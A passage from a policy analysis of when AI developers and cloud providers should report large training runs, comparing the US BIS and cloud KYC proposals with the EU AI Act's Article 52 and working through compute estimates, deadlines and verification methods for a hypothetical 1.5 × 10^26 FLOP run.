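Notice of the same run could be 47 days early or 44 days late, depending on which document counts. Tying notice to an earlier event gives more warning but less information about the run, so a contract alone should probably not trigger a notice.

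A workable definition would say that a developer plans a run once a person with authority has approved money, signed a contract or reserved chips for it, and a reasonable estimate puts its compute above the threshold. The reporting period would begin with the earliest of those commitments. Because the estimate only has to be a reasonable one, and not one the developer has actually made, a developer could not escape the duty by never doing the calculation. Under EU guidance, developers are already expected to estimate compute before a large run starts.

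### When the plan changes

Plans for large runs can change considerably in three months, but under the proposal a developer would not have to tell BIS about a change until its next quarterly filing. The 14-day deadline for corrections would apply only to filings that were incomplete when the company sent them.

A run can become reportable after it starts. Suppose the developer plans to use its 50,000 chips for only 50 days, for a total of about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and so has nothing to report. On day 40 the results look good, and it extends the run to 90 days. It now plans to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and at the current rate it will do so on day 58. The notice would arrive by day 47 under a one-week rule, but might not arrive until after the run has ended under the quarterly calendar.

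If a reported run shrinks below the threshold, the developer should be able to withdraw the notice. The regulator should keep the original, though, and ask what will happen to the spare chips, because the developer may have divided one large run into two smaller ones. If a run is cancelled, the developer should give the date of the decision and say whether it has released the hardware. Postponed runs need their own label, because a run delayed by eight months would otherwise drop out of the six-month look-ahead and seem to have been cancelled.

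A drafter could require an amendment when the compute estimate changes by more than 30% (the margin of error the European Commission accepts), the start date moves by more than two weeks, or the run moves to another site. Any change that takes the estimate across the threshold should also require one, regardless of its size.

Amendments also help with notices for runs that never happen. Developers risk a penalty for omitting a run but not for listing one they never carry out, so some will report too much. This need not create much work for BIS, which would receive only 60 filings a year even if 15 companies each filed four times. The greater danger is that officials will stop taking the notices seriously. MIRI suggested that BIS track how well developers predict their own plans over six months. If developers use amendments to record cancellations, officials can see which companies' forecasts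 usually come true and spend their time accordingly.

### Making the notice specific enough to use

A large developer could report "one or more training runs above 10^26 operations in the next six months" and repeat the sentence every quarter. It would be true, and it would tell officials almost nothing. The proposal left the details to later questions, so a vague first email could cost a month or more. It is better to ask for a few firm facts at the start, for each run separately. A notice for the example run might look like this:

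| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responsible person | Name of the executive who can commit or release the chips |
| Planned dates | 1 June to 30 August |
| Hardware | 50,000 H100s, with their location and owner |
| Expected compute | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a range of 7.7 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Basis of the estimate | Chips, time and peak speed, at 40% utilisation and a range of 20% to 60% |
| Evidence of the plan | Cloud contract of 1 February and board approval of 10 March |
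| Security | Who can copy checkpoints, and how staff control access to them |
| Stopping the run | Who can order a stop, and the steps staff would take |
| First checkpoint test | Proposed date and evaluator |

The range matters as much as the central figure because it lets officials see whether a later estimate is a surprise. The hardware entry follows a recommendation in Chaudhry (2024). That comment for the Future of Life Institute, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, recommends that developers report which hardware they use. MIRI wanted similar information and asked how operators would shut a cluster down and who could authorise the shutdown.

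The notice does not need to include the model's architecture or training data. Companies still have good reason to protect what it does include, because a competitor could use it to guess when a new model will appear and how large it will be. BIS promised to treat filings as confidential. CCIA and the Chamber also wanted an explicit exemption from public-records requests, and CCIA objected to sending the information by email. A secure online form would resolve the objection to email and give every filing a reliable date.

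### Informal plans and the hardware record

A developer can still delay its duty to report by keeping its plan unofficial. Executives might agree on a run in March, leave the approval unsigned until 16 April and report on 15 April that they have no approved plan. Under a one-week rule, they would gain nothing by waiting for a filing date to pass, but they could still put off signing until the day before training. No definition of intention entirely solves this, because officials cannot know what executives have privately agreed.

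But they can find out what the company has reserved. Someone has to order or rent 50,000 linked chips, arrange the power and schedule the job well before a run starts, and this can't be done in secret. If a cloud provider owns the chips, it has its own dated copy of the contract, which the developer cannot alter. If that contract reserves the cluster for a training run from 1 June, an executive will struggle to claim that the company had no plan in April.

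Chaudhry proposed building on such records with a registry of large chip clusters. Cloud providers would report how many chips they hold, chipmakers would report large sales, and BIS could compare both with developers' notices. He and IAPS also recommended a way for employees to report directly to the government. Employees may be the government's only source of information about an agreement that executives have not put in writing.

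Hardware records are better evidence of when a company prepared than of what it was preparing for. A developer that owns its data centre may have bought the chips a year earlier for general use. If so, only its internal schedule shows when it assigned them to the run. The rule should therefore require developers to keep those schedules and their compute estimates for several years.

A drafter could also require any developer that reserves enough capacity to pass 10^26 FLOP to state within a week whether it intends a single large run. A company with other uses for the chips could answer in one sentence. If it later decided to do a large run, it would have to file a planning notice, and the regulator could compare the date of that notice with the date the company's staff assigned the chips to the run.

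## Deciding when a developer knows that a run will exceed the threshold

The EU's trigger depends on what a developer knows about a run, so officials do not have to prove that anyone approved a plan. Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, as currently shown on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest, after a model passes the 10^25 threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met".

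The EU rule has no filing calendar, which helps when a developer decides late to start a run. For the developer that decides on 20 April to start the example run on 1 June, the EU notice is due by 4 May, 28 days before the run, provided that it knew the run's approximate size when it decided. Its first report under the American proposal would come 44 days into the run.

Lawmakers thought developers could tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing resources in advance, according to the Act's preamble (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 112 Notification of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The notice lets the AI Office anticipate new models and talk to developers early. The recital treats this early contact as especially important for planned open-source models, because compliance may be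 harder to ensure after release.

A developer usually knows by the time it plans a run whether the run will exceed the threshold, but not always. It may have an approved plan for a run whose size it cannot yet estimate well. Or it may expect a run to stay below the threshold, then learn halfway through that higher utilisation or a longer schedule will take the run over it.

### Estimating before the run starts

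Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, before the large pre-training run begins, the developer estimates the cumulative compute for the whole model, including any post-training it already plans to do. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it does not, the developer should closely monitor the compute it has used and expects to use, during training and for the rest of the model's life. A developer may therefore have to notify the Commission a year after release if further training takes the model over the threshold.

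The notice can be short. It should give the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how the developer reached it, including any approximations. For the example run, the developer could report 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and list the number of chips, the duration, the peak speed and the assumed utilisation. If it had used the formula based on parameters and tokens, it would list the numbers of each instead, and officials might learn nothing about the hardware. The guidelines do not list a start date among the notice's contents, so the Commission may have to ask for one before it can schedule any tests.

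The developer should compare its compute estimate with the threshold before rounding it for the notice. The presumption of systemic risk applies to models that exceed 10^25 FLOP. An estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP is above that threshold, but rounding it to 1.0 × 10^25 makes it appear only to equal the threshold.

The Commission applies its 30% margin of error to the reported estimate and expects developers to document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. A reported 2.3 × 10^25 could therefore represent anything from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the second significant figure means little.

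The 30% margin is still hard to meet for a developer that has not yet measured utilisation. In the example run, utilisation of 20% to 60% gives a compute range of about 50% on either side of the central estimate. To bring the error within 30%, the developer would have to know that utilisation will fall between 28% and 52%, and it may not know that until it has run its scaling experiments. But even the lowest compute estimate is far above 10^25 FLOP, so the developer should file on time with the wider range and send a better estimate after the experiments.

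### A run just below the threshold

The procedure is hardest to apply when the estimate is close to 10^25. Suppose a smaller developer has 5,000 H100s, a tenth as many as the example cluster, and estimates that its model will take 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. With a margin of error of 30% either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The estimate is below the threshold, so no notice is due at the start, even though the top of the range is above it.

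The guidelines also call for early notice if the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, but they do not attach a probability to that phrase. If errors followed a normal distribution and the 30% margin covered 95% of them, this run would have about a 23% chance of exceeding 10^25 FLOP, which few people would call likely. A run estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have about a 72% chance on the same assumptions, so a notice would be due, although the run could still finish below the threshold.

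Now suppose the developer decides on day 40 to add post-training that will raise the estimated total by 20%, to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows what follows if the cluster keeps running at about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, with no break between the two stages.

| Event | Day | Compute used so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developer decides to add post-training | 40 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training ends | 52 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
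| Notice due, two weeks after the decision | 54 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Run passes the threshold | 58 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Post-training ends | 63 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Notice due if only the crossing counted | 72 | 1.08 × 10^25 |

Requiring notice once a developer knows that a run will exceed the threshold makes the deadline 18 days earlier. That is enough to inform the Commission before training ends, but not enough to arrange much of an evaluation.

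If the developer had intended the extra post-training from the beginning, its first estimate should have been 1.08 × 10^25, and the notice would have been due within two weeks of that estimate. A developer near the threshold therefore has a reason to leave its post-training plans vague. An official who suspects this can ask when the developer prepared the post-training data and reserved chips for that stage.

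A drafter could reduce the problem by requiring a provisional notice whenever the upper end of the estimated range exceeds the threshold. With a 30% margin, that would cover every estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, including this one. Some of those runs would stay below 10^25 FLOP, so the notice should lapse if the final count is also below that. A drafter could instead require a second estimate before post-training starts, which would produce fewer unnecessary notices but, in this example, give the Commission less warning.

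### How early the developer knows

Erben and colleagues propose that the notice a developer gives when it commits resources be the first in a series of reports. They date that commitment in three ways, and the gaps between the dates matter more once the developer has another two weeks to file.

| Description in the study | Time before training | Last filing date for the example run |
|---|---|---|
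| Commitment of resources, in the table of stages | Days to 2 weeks | Day 0 to day 13 |
| Developer has sufficient certainty, in the summary | 1 to 3 weeks | Day −7 to day 7 |
| Decisions on compute are final, in the summary's recommendation | 3 to 4 weeks | Day −14 to day −7 |

Only the last row guarantees a notice before training. A developer that commits its chips the day before the run and files on the last permitted day would notify the Commission on day 13, eight days after the example run passed the threshold. By then the run would have used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If a regulator needs the notice before training, the rule should set a deadline before the run starts, such as 14 days before, as well as one counted from the date the developer knows the run will exceed the threshold.

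For a very large run, waiting until the developer commits resources is also later than Article 52 seems to allow. If the developer of the example run got half the chips, half the time and half the utilisation it expected, the run would still total about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The developer therefore knows that it will pass the threshold once it has settled on a single large run, which in the invented history is 20 April at the latest. Two weeks from that date gives a deadline of 4 May. If the developer instead waits until staff reserve the chips on 20 May and then takes two weeks to file, its notice arrives on 3 June, two days into training and 30 days after that deadline. The study's recommendation works better for a run close to the threshold, where the developer may need its final configuration to tell whether the run will exceed it.

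By the time it commits resources, a developer can supply much more than the two items in the guidelines. Erben and colleagues list five kinds of information that it should have:

- the computing capacity for each phase of training, including the number and type of chips
- the expected utilisation and numerical precision
- the method behind the compute estimate, with assumptions about the model's architecture, the amount of data and hardware failures
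- the shortest and longest planned duration
- a timeline with the main milestones and the expected completion date

These details would let an official check the estimate by recalculating it. If the example run could last between 80 and 100 days, the first two items give a total of 1.4 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The timeline would also show when there will be a checkpoint to test. The third item is the most commercially sensitive, and according to the study, the amount of documentation should depend on what the regulator needs to verify. For an early notice, the hardware, duration and timeline are probably enough, and the Commission could ask for the architecture only if the figures looked wrong.

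### Who decides what a developer knew

The phrase "it becomes known" does not specify who has to know. It could mean the day someone at the company calculates the total, or the day a competent developer would have done so. Under the first reading, a developer could postpone its duty to report by not doing the calculation.

The guidelines support the broader reading, since they refer to what a developer can reasonably foresee and say that it should estimate the compute before the run. But they do not bind developers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges. A developer could argue in court that the Act requires it to report what it knows, but not to find out whether a run will exceed the threshold. That argument would be hard to make because the recital assumes that developers are able to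 know before training ends.

It is also unclear how sure the developer has to be. Erben and colleagues asked for a clear standard of "reasonable certainty", whereas the guidelines refer to what is reasonably likely. A developer with a 72% chance of passing the threshold would have to notify under the guidelines but might wait if the law required reasonable certainty. The lower standard makes more sense for a notice meant to give early warning, because a late notice can deprive the regulator of weeks of preparation, while an unnecessary one takes a few hours of work.

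In practice, the developer alone first judges whether it knows that a run will exceed the threshold, and the Commission can review that judgement only after learning of the run. As with plans, the useful evidence at that point is dated records, especially the compute estimate and the results of scaling experiments. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, which an employee could use to report that managers had seen an estimate above the threshold months earlier.

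If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the developer. The additional duties for such models apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even if the Commission finds out much later. A developer that doesn't notify may still avoid scrutiny while the model is in training.

A developer can gain only limited time by claiming ignorance, because crossing the threshold also triggers the duty to report. In the example run, a crossing notice is due by day 19 whatever the developer says it knew. That is still 47 days later than a notice on 4 May, and leaves none of the time before training.

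A rule could reduce disputes about what a developer knew by requiring a dated estimate of its compute for every large pre-training run, including those expected to stay below the threshold. The developer would complete the estimate at least 30 days before the run starts, have a responsible executive sign it and keep it on file. If the estimate turned out to be too low, officials could check whether its assumptions were reasonable at the time. Failing to prepare an estimate would itself be a breach, so officials would not have to prove what anyone at the developer knew.

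### Arguing about risk before the model exists

Under Article 52(2), a developer can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but it has to present them with its notification. A developer that notifies earlier has less evidence to present, and one that files 28 days before training has no model to test.

The guidelines try to make this possible by accepting forecasts. A developer can submit benchmark scores predicted, for example, by training small models and projecting how a larger one will perform. The European Commission strongly advises the developer to also describe the architecture, data, training techniques, expected tool use and anything else that may affect the model's capabilities. The developer has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

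A developer can most easily argue for an exemption on the grounds that its model will fall well short of the most advanced ones. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models, so the standard rises as they improve. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold, so the borderline run, at 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, has a better chance of exemption than the example run, at 1.5 × 10^26. Planned safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that remains.

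Erben and colleagues recognise that the presumption is hard to rebut at this stage and suggest comparisons with existing models of similar architecture or function. Such comparisons can mislead if the existing model is old. Training becomes more efficient each year, so a developer that points to a two-year-old model trained with 10^25 FLOP would understate what its own model is likely to do. Forecasts based on its current training methods would be more convincing, especially if it can show that its forecasts for previous models were accurate.

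The study also mentions a more systematic way to check such forecasts. A developer would predict a model's test results before full training, and the regulator would later compare the predictions with the actual scores. A developer with a poor record could face additional requirements. When officials assess rebuttals, these records would give them some basis for trusting one company's forecast more than another's, but would not help a newcomer that has no record.

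Submitting a rebuttal does not suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send a draft decision and let the developer respond. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must then notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, so an unexpectedly strong checkpoint could bring the model back under the rules. The Commission can also reverse an acceptance that it based on misleading information.

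If a developer notifies early and its forecast fails to convince the Commission, the procedure does not provide for a second attempt, even if tests later show that the finished model is unremarkable. Article 52(5) lets developers request a reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated the model under Article 52(4) because of its capabilities or impact.

This could discourage developers from giving notice promptly, because a developer that waits until the run crosses the threshold can include checkpoint results in its rebuttal. The simplest remedy would be to set separate deadlines, so that the notice is due as soon as the developer knows and the rebuttal can follow at any time up to release. The public would lose no protection, because the duties would still apply in the meantime.

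### Models not meant for the EU market

The most serious gap concerns developers that do not intend to offer the model in Europe. The AI Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A strict reader might conclude that no model is covered during training and that the duty to notify starts only at release.

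That reading would make the foreknowledge trigger almost useless, since Article 52 plainly provides for some notices before a model exists. The better interpretation is that the duty applies early if the developer intends to release the model in the EU. The guidelines support this interpretation. When the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, the European Commission expected notice within two weeks from developers that were training or planning a model above the threshold "with a view to placing the model on the market". The Commission's FAQ also refers to models "to be placed on the EU market".

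But this makes the trigger depend on intention again. A developer can train first and decide later where to sell. If the developer of the example run decides on day 80 to offer the model in Europe, the two weeks would presumably start then, by analogy with the August 2025 deadline, and the notice would be due on day 94, after training has ended. The Commission could object that a company with millions of European users was always likely to release the model there, but that argument would be weaker against a company that had never sold anything in the EU.

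A developer can also prohibit distribution and use of its model in the EU. If it does so "in a clear and unequivocal way" and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the other company is responsible under the guidelines. That company had no part in the original training run and may not know how much compute the run used.

The guidelines treat a model used only inside a company as released on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues for wider coverage, saying that a model should count as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service for its own use in the EU. On this view, the exemption for scientific research is narrow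 and would not cover a model that also helps to develop products.

Pistillo still considers the question open, and there are good arguments against coverage. The Act's main provision on scope mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems, while general-purpose models have to be placed on the market. A recital also excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The case for coverage is strongest for a model that staff in Europe use to build a commercial product, and much weaker for one that only researchers in California use, even if it is more capable.

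The gap matters in practice because a model used only internally could cause harm in Europe even if its developer never planned to release it there. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in at Hugging Face. If internal use does count, the developer needs to consider it when making the estimate before training, because the early deadline will have passed by the time staff start using the model.

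A legislature that wants notice of every large run by the companies it regulates should therefore base the duty to report on the training itself, as the American proposal did. The EU could instead presume that any developer already selling general-purpose models in Europe intends to release its next one there, unless the developer states otherwise in writing before training. This presumption would not cover companies with no European business, but it would prevent an established developer from delaying its notice by leaving its sales plans undecided.

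## Reporting when cumulative compute crosses the threshold

The duty to file a crossing notice depends on measured compute, so nobody has to establish what the developer planned or foresaw. But the notice gives the regulator no information before training starts, and how much of the run is left when it arrives depends on the threshold, the size of the run and the filing deadline.

### Keeping the running total

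The developer starts counting when pre-training begins and adds each day's computation to a running total. It can use either the token formula or the hardware formula, with measured figures instead of estimates.

Compute totals based on hardware use and on token counts can differ. When a hardware failure sends the run back to its last checkpoint, the chips process some tokens a second time. A hardware count includes that repeated work, but a token count may not. A rule should therefore specify whether repeated work counts, and developers should not switch methods partway through a run.

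The developer also needs a warning level below the threshold, so that someone starts preparing the notice in time. One reasonable choice is 77% of the threshold, because a total that is 30% higher than the recorded one would then just reach it. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the warning level is 7.7 × 10^25, which the example run reaches on day 45. From then on, the developer can project the crossing date:

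days to crossing = (threshold − total so far) ÷ average compute per day

The example run is still 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP below the threshold and performs 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so it will cross in about 13.5 days. The developer should repeat the calculation whenever utilisation or the number of working chips changes.

A warning set at a percentage of the threshold leaves little time to report when the run is very large compared with the threshold. The example run reaches 77% of 10^25 FLOP on day 4 and crosses the next day. A developer in that position should prepare the notice before training starts. Setting the warning in days, such as two weeks before the projected crossing, is simpler.

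The rule has to define when a run officially crosses the threshold, because the developer may record its cumulative compute only once a day. The crossing date could be the first day on which the total at midnight, in a stated time zone, exceeds the threshold.

An accurate compute count matters more than the exact hour of the crossing. The European Commission's 30% margin is sensible for a forecast but too loose for a count of compute already used. If the developer's records were 30% too low, the example run would appear to cross 10^26 on day 83 instead of day 58, a delay much longer than the filing deadline. Once training is under way, the developer knows how many chips it is using and how heavily it is using them, so a drafter could reasonably ask for a margin of 5% or 10%.

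Finally, the developer files a notice, which can give the crossing date, the cumulative compute, the measured utilisation, the projected final total and the expected end date. It should also list the checkpoints that officials could test. Most of this is quick to write if the developer has had warning of the crossing.

### When the example run crosses

The table shows the timetable for the example run's two threshold crossings. It uses the two-week deadline in the EU's AI Act for the lower threshold and the 15-day deadline in a US proposal for cloud providers for the higher one.

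| Event | Day | Date | Compute used by the end of that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts | 0 | 1 June | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Run passes 10^25 | 5 | 6 June | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Notice due two weeks later | 19 | 20 June | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Run reaches the warning level for 10^26 | 45 | 16 July | 7.9 × 10^25 |
| Run passes 10^26 | 58 | 29 July | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Notice due 15 days later | 73 | 13 August | 1.3 × 10^26 |
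| Training ends | 90 | 30 August | 1.5 × 10^26 |

By the time the first notice is due, the run has used more than three times the threshold compute. The second notice is due with 17 days of training left. A three-day deadline would move that notice up to day 61, with 29 days left, and would be practical for a developer that had been projecting the date for two weeks.

These dates depend on utilisation. At 60%, the run would pass the two thresholds on days 3 and 39. At 20%, it would pass 10^25 on day 11 and never reach 10^26, so no notice would be due for the higher threshold.

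They also depend on the size of the run. If compute accumulates at a steady rate, the share of the run completed at the crossing equals the threshold divided by the planned total compute, so a larger run crosses the same threshold proportionally earlier. The next table shows this for 90-day runs at 40% utilisation.

| H100 chips | Planned total (FLOP) | Passes 10^25 | Passes 10^26 | Training left when the 15-day notice for 10^26 is due |
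|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Day 8 | Day 83 | None |
| 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Day 5 | Day 58 | 17 days |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | Day 2 | Day 29 | 46 days |
| 300,000 | 9.2 × 10^26 | Day 0 | Day 9 | 66 days |

A run can also be larger because it lasts longer. If the example run used its 50,000 chips for 180 days, it would still cross 10^26 on day 58, but that would be about a third of the way through instead of two thirds.

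A crossing notice thus gives the most time for the largest runs, which is probably what a regulator wants, but it fails for runs just above the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a 15-day deadline, a 90-day run that used between 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would end before its notice was due. If officials want to test checkpoints, they should set the reporting threshold well below the size of the runs that concern them. A threshold of 10^25 is low enough for the example run, and makes the crossing notice almost a notice that training has started.

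### What a cloud provider can count

A regulator that relies on the developer's compute count may want a second source. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers keep records of large customers and help verify what those customers report. Its account of the data that providers already collect draws partly on six interviews with commercial providers.

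Billing records show which chips a customer used, how many and for how long, and are hard for customers to falsify. Providers also know the network layout, including which machines can exchange data quickly enough to work on the same model. They measure power use and traffic between machines for maintenance, and some record how busy each chip is. But they do not normally inspect the customer's code or data. A provider can therefore learn the chip-hours and the layout from ordinary billing data, but not the number of operations or their purpose.

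The provider can convert chip-hours to operations in two ways. It can multiply the hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation, or it can read the counters built into the chips, which is more accurate but may require a tool from the chipmaker. Either way, the total is only an upper bound on the size of any one training run.

The first method is sensitive to its assumptions, such as the chips' peak speed. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s per chip, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26. A regulator should therefore publish the peak speed that providers must use for each type of chip.

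### A floor in chip-hours

A provider can avoid guessing utilisation if it only wants to know which customers it can ignore. No chip works faster than its peak speed, so dividing the threshold by that speed gives the smallest number of chip-hours that could reach it. For 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 16-bit precision:

10^25 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 2.8 million H100-hours

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. At the chip's 8-bit speed, the floor falls by about half, to 1.4 million hours. This lower figure is the safe one to use because the provider cannot tell from a bill which number format the customer used. It cannot assume 16-bit, since developers have trained large models in 8-bit formats, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out.

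An account that has used fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours cannot have passed 10^25 FLOP with those chips and needs no scrutiny. A customer with fewer than about 650 H100s cannot use that many hours in 90 days. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figures are 14 million H100-hours and about 6,500 H100s.

Chip-hours should be counted over a limited period, because even a modest customer will eventually reach any total. A company that rents 160 H100s and runs them continuously uses 1.4 million chip-hours in a year, perhaps without training anything large. Counting only the last six months would keep customers with fewer than about 320 chips below that total. It would also miss a very slow training run, but few developers would want to carry one out.

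Passing the floor is weak evidence that a run has crossed the threshold. The example run uses 1.2 million chip-hours a day, so it passes the 8-bit floor for 10^25 on day 1 and the 8-bit floor for 10^26 on day 11, 47 days before it actually crosses 10^26. If a provider reported every customer that passed the floor, the regulator would receive many reports about customers that never trained a large model. When a customer passes the floor, the provider should first check whether fast links connect the chips, and then ask the customer what the chips are for.

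### The January 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The US Commerce Department proposed a reporting duty for cloud providers eight months before BIS proposed one for developers. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, which banks call "know your customer" (KYC). Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer used their hardware to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

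The provider had to file the report within 15 calendar days of a "covered transaction" or of learning that one had occurred. The report had to identify the customer and its owners, and give the means of payment and the internet addresses used. It also had to include the estimated number of operations in the training run, the expected start and completion dates, and details of how the customer protected its model weights. If the department asked for more information, the provider had another 15 days to answer.

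The rule could apply before a run crossed the threshold, so it was not simply a crossing notice filed by the cloud provider. A transaction was covered if it "results or could result" in training such a model, and the definition of a transaction included proposed ones. In the rule's first example, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's hardware. That agreement is already a covered transaction, even though training has not started.

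Another example is closer to reporting when a run crosses a threshold. The model's original specifications fall outside the rule, but changes made after training starts give the provider reason to believe that the finished model will fall within it. The duty still depends on what the provider expects the model to become, as with the EU's foreknowledge trigger, so it can apply even if the run has not passed any compute threshold.

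Suppose the example run's developer is foreign and rents its chips from an American provider under the 1 February cloud contract. If the contract specifies the run, the provider's report is due on 16 February, 105 days before training starts. If the 15-day deadline instead started when the run crossed 10^26, the report would be due on 13 August, almost six months later.

If the contract only reserves 50,000 linked chips, it is harder to tell whether the provider must report. Such a cluster plainly "could" train a large model, so on a literal reading the provider should report every large rental to a foreign customer. The wording on knowledge gives providers more reason to adopt this cautious reading. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider's deliberate refusal to look could count as evidence that it knew. The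 department's explanatory notes in the Federal Register (2024) also describe a violation in which a provider "knows or should know" of a reportable transaction and does not report it.

The proposal had no compute threshold either. The department would have set the technical conditions later in separate interpretive rules. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024), the policy researcher Tim Fist objected that providers would need a definition they could measure in advance, and suggested that the department clarify whether the order's compute thresholds applied. He also doubted that foreign developers would want an American cloud company, often a direct competitor, to collect information about their training practices.

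The largest omission was domestic customers. If the customer and all its main owners were American, the provider had nothing to report. The example run would then have gone unreported under this rule, whatever its size. The department thought the rule might affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, but the upper figure included every American telecommunications reseller, and few of those are likely to own enough chips to reach even the chip-hour floor.

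The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the proposal by December 2026, so providers have no duty to file these reports. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the text as proposed in March 2025. The instruction to require training reports came from Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The identity checks came from a separate order that President Trump signed in 2021.

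A newer American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), affects some of the same customers. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires an export licence for advanced chips destined for data centres that supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

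That is a limit on capacity, which a provider can check when signing a contract. At full 8-bit speed, 760 H100s would need about 77 days to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule applies long before a customer could reach that total. However, officials cannot learn from the rule whether anyone is training a model.

### Totals split among several cloud providers

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud providers' billing data do not give total compute use across providers. A high threshold is therefore easy to avoid if only cloud providers have to report.

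Suppose the developer of the example run trains with one provider for 45 days, then copies a checkpoint to another and trains there for the remaining 45. Each provider counts 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so neither sees the run cross 10^26. Staying below 10^25 at every provider would be much harder, because the developer would need at least 16 providers with 50,000 linked chips each and would have to move the model about every six days.

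Heim and colleagues recommend that providers also measure the rate of computation. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a run must average about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation. Both providers in the 45-day example would measure 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s and could report the customer within days, even though neither would ever record a total above the threshold.

A rate check works less well if the developer uses two clusters at the same time. With 25,000 chips in each, each provider would see only 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But the two halves of the run would have to exchange results, and providers already meter data entering and leaving their clusters. Regular heavy traffic to another company's data centre would be a reason to ask questions.

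Providers also have to recognise when two accounts belong to the same customer. The 2024 proposal would have helped by requiring providers to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a foreign customer or exercised substantial control over it. Fist doubted that this would stop a determined evader, because a customer who can afford a frontier run can also afford shell companies and false papers. The duty to report a crossing should therefore fall on the developer, whose total includes compute from all its providers and its own chips. The cloud providers' figures can then serve as a check.

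### Inference mistaken for training

Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, can use as many chips as training. Inference for a popular chatbot could easily pass the chip-hour floor every month. If a provider counts all that computation as one training run, it will wrongly report that a run crossed the threshold.

Large training runs have recognisable features. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that identified which of ten model architectures an AI workload used, with 95% accuracy. They warn that the result may not hold in commercial clusters, because researchers in this field mostly ran the test workloads themselves, with more uniform software and fewer types of hardware than a real provider would have.

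Even 95% accuracy would not be good enough for automatic reporting. Suppose a provider has 200 accounts above the floor and five of them are training large models. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would wrongly flag about ten of the other 195, so around two thirds of the reports would be false. The provider should use the classifier to decide which customers to ask, then check their answers against the usage records before filing a report.

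Single measurements are even less reliable. Power use can reveal a large, steady job, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a climate simulation or a financial model can look the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rejects numerical precision as a reliable sign of training and suggests checking whether the model's weights keep changing in memory. In 2025, it expected this to be feasible in under three years. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses chip readings that are always available and does not slow the customer's work. Its designers also tested it against operators trying to disguise training, which earlier accuracy figures mostly do not account for.

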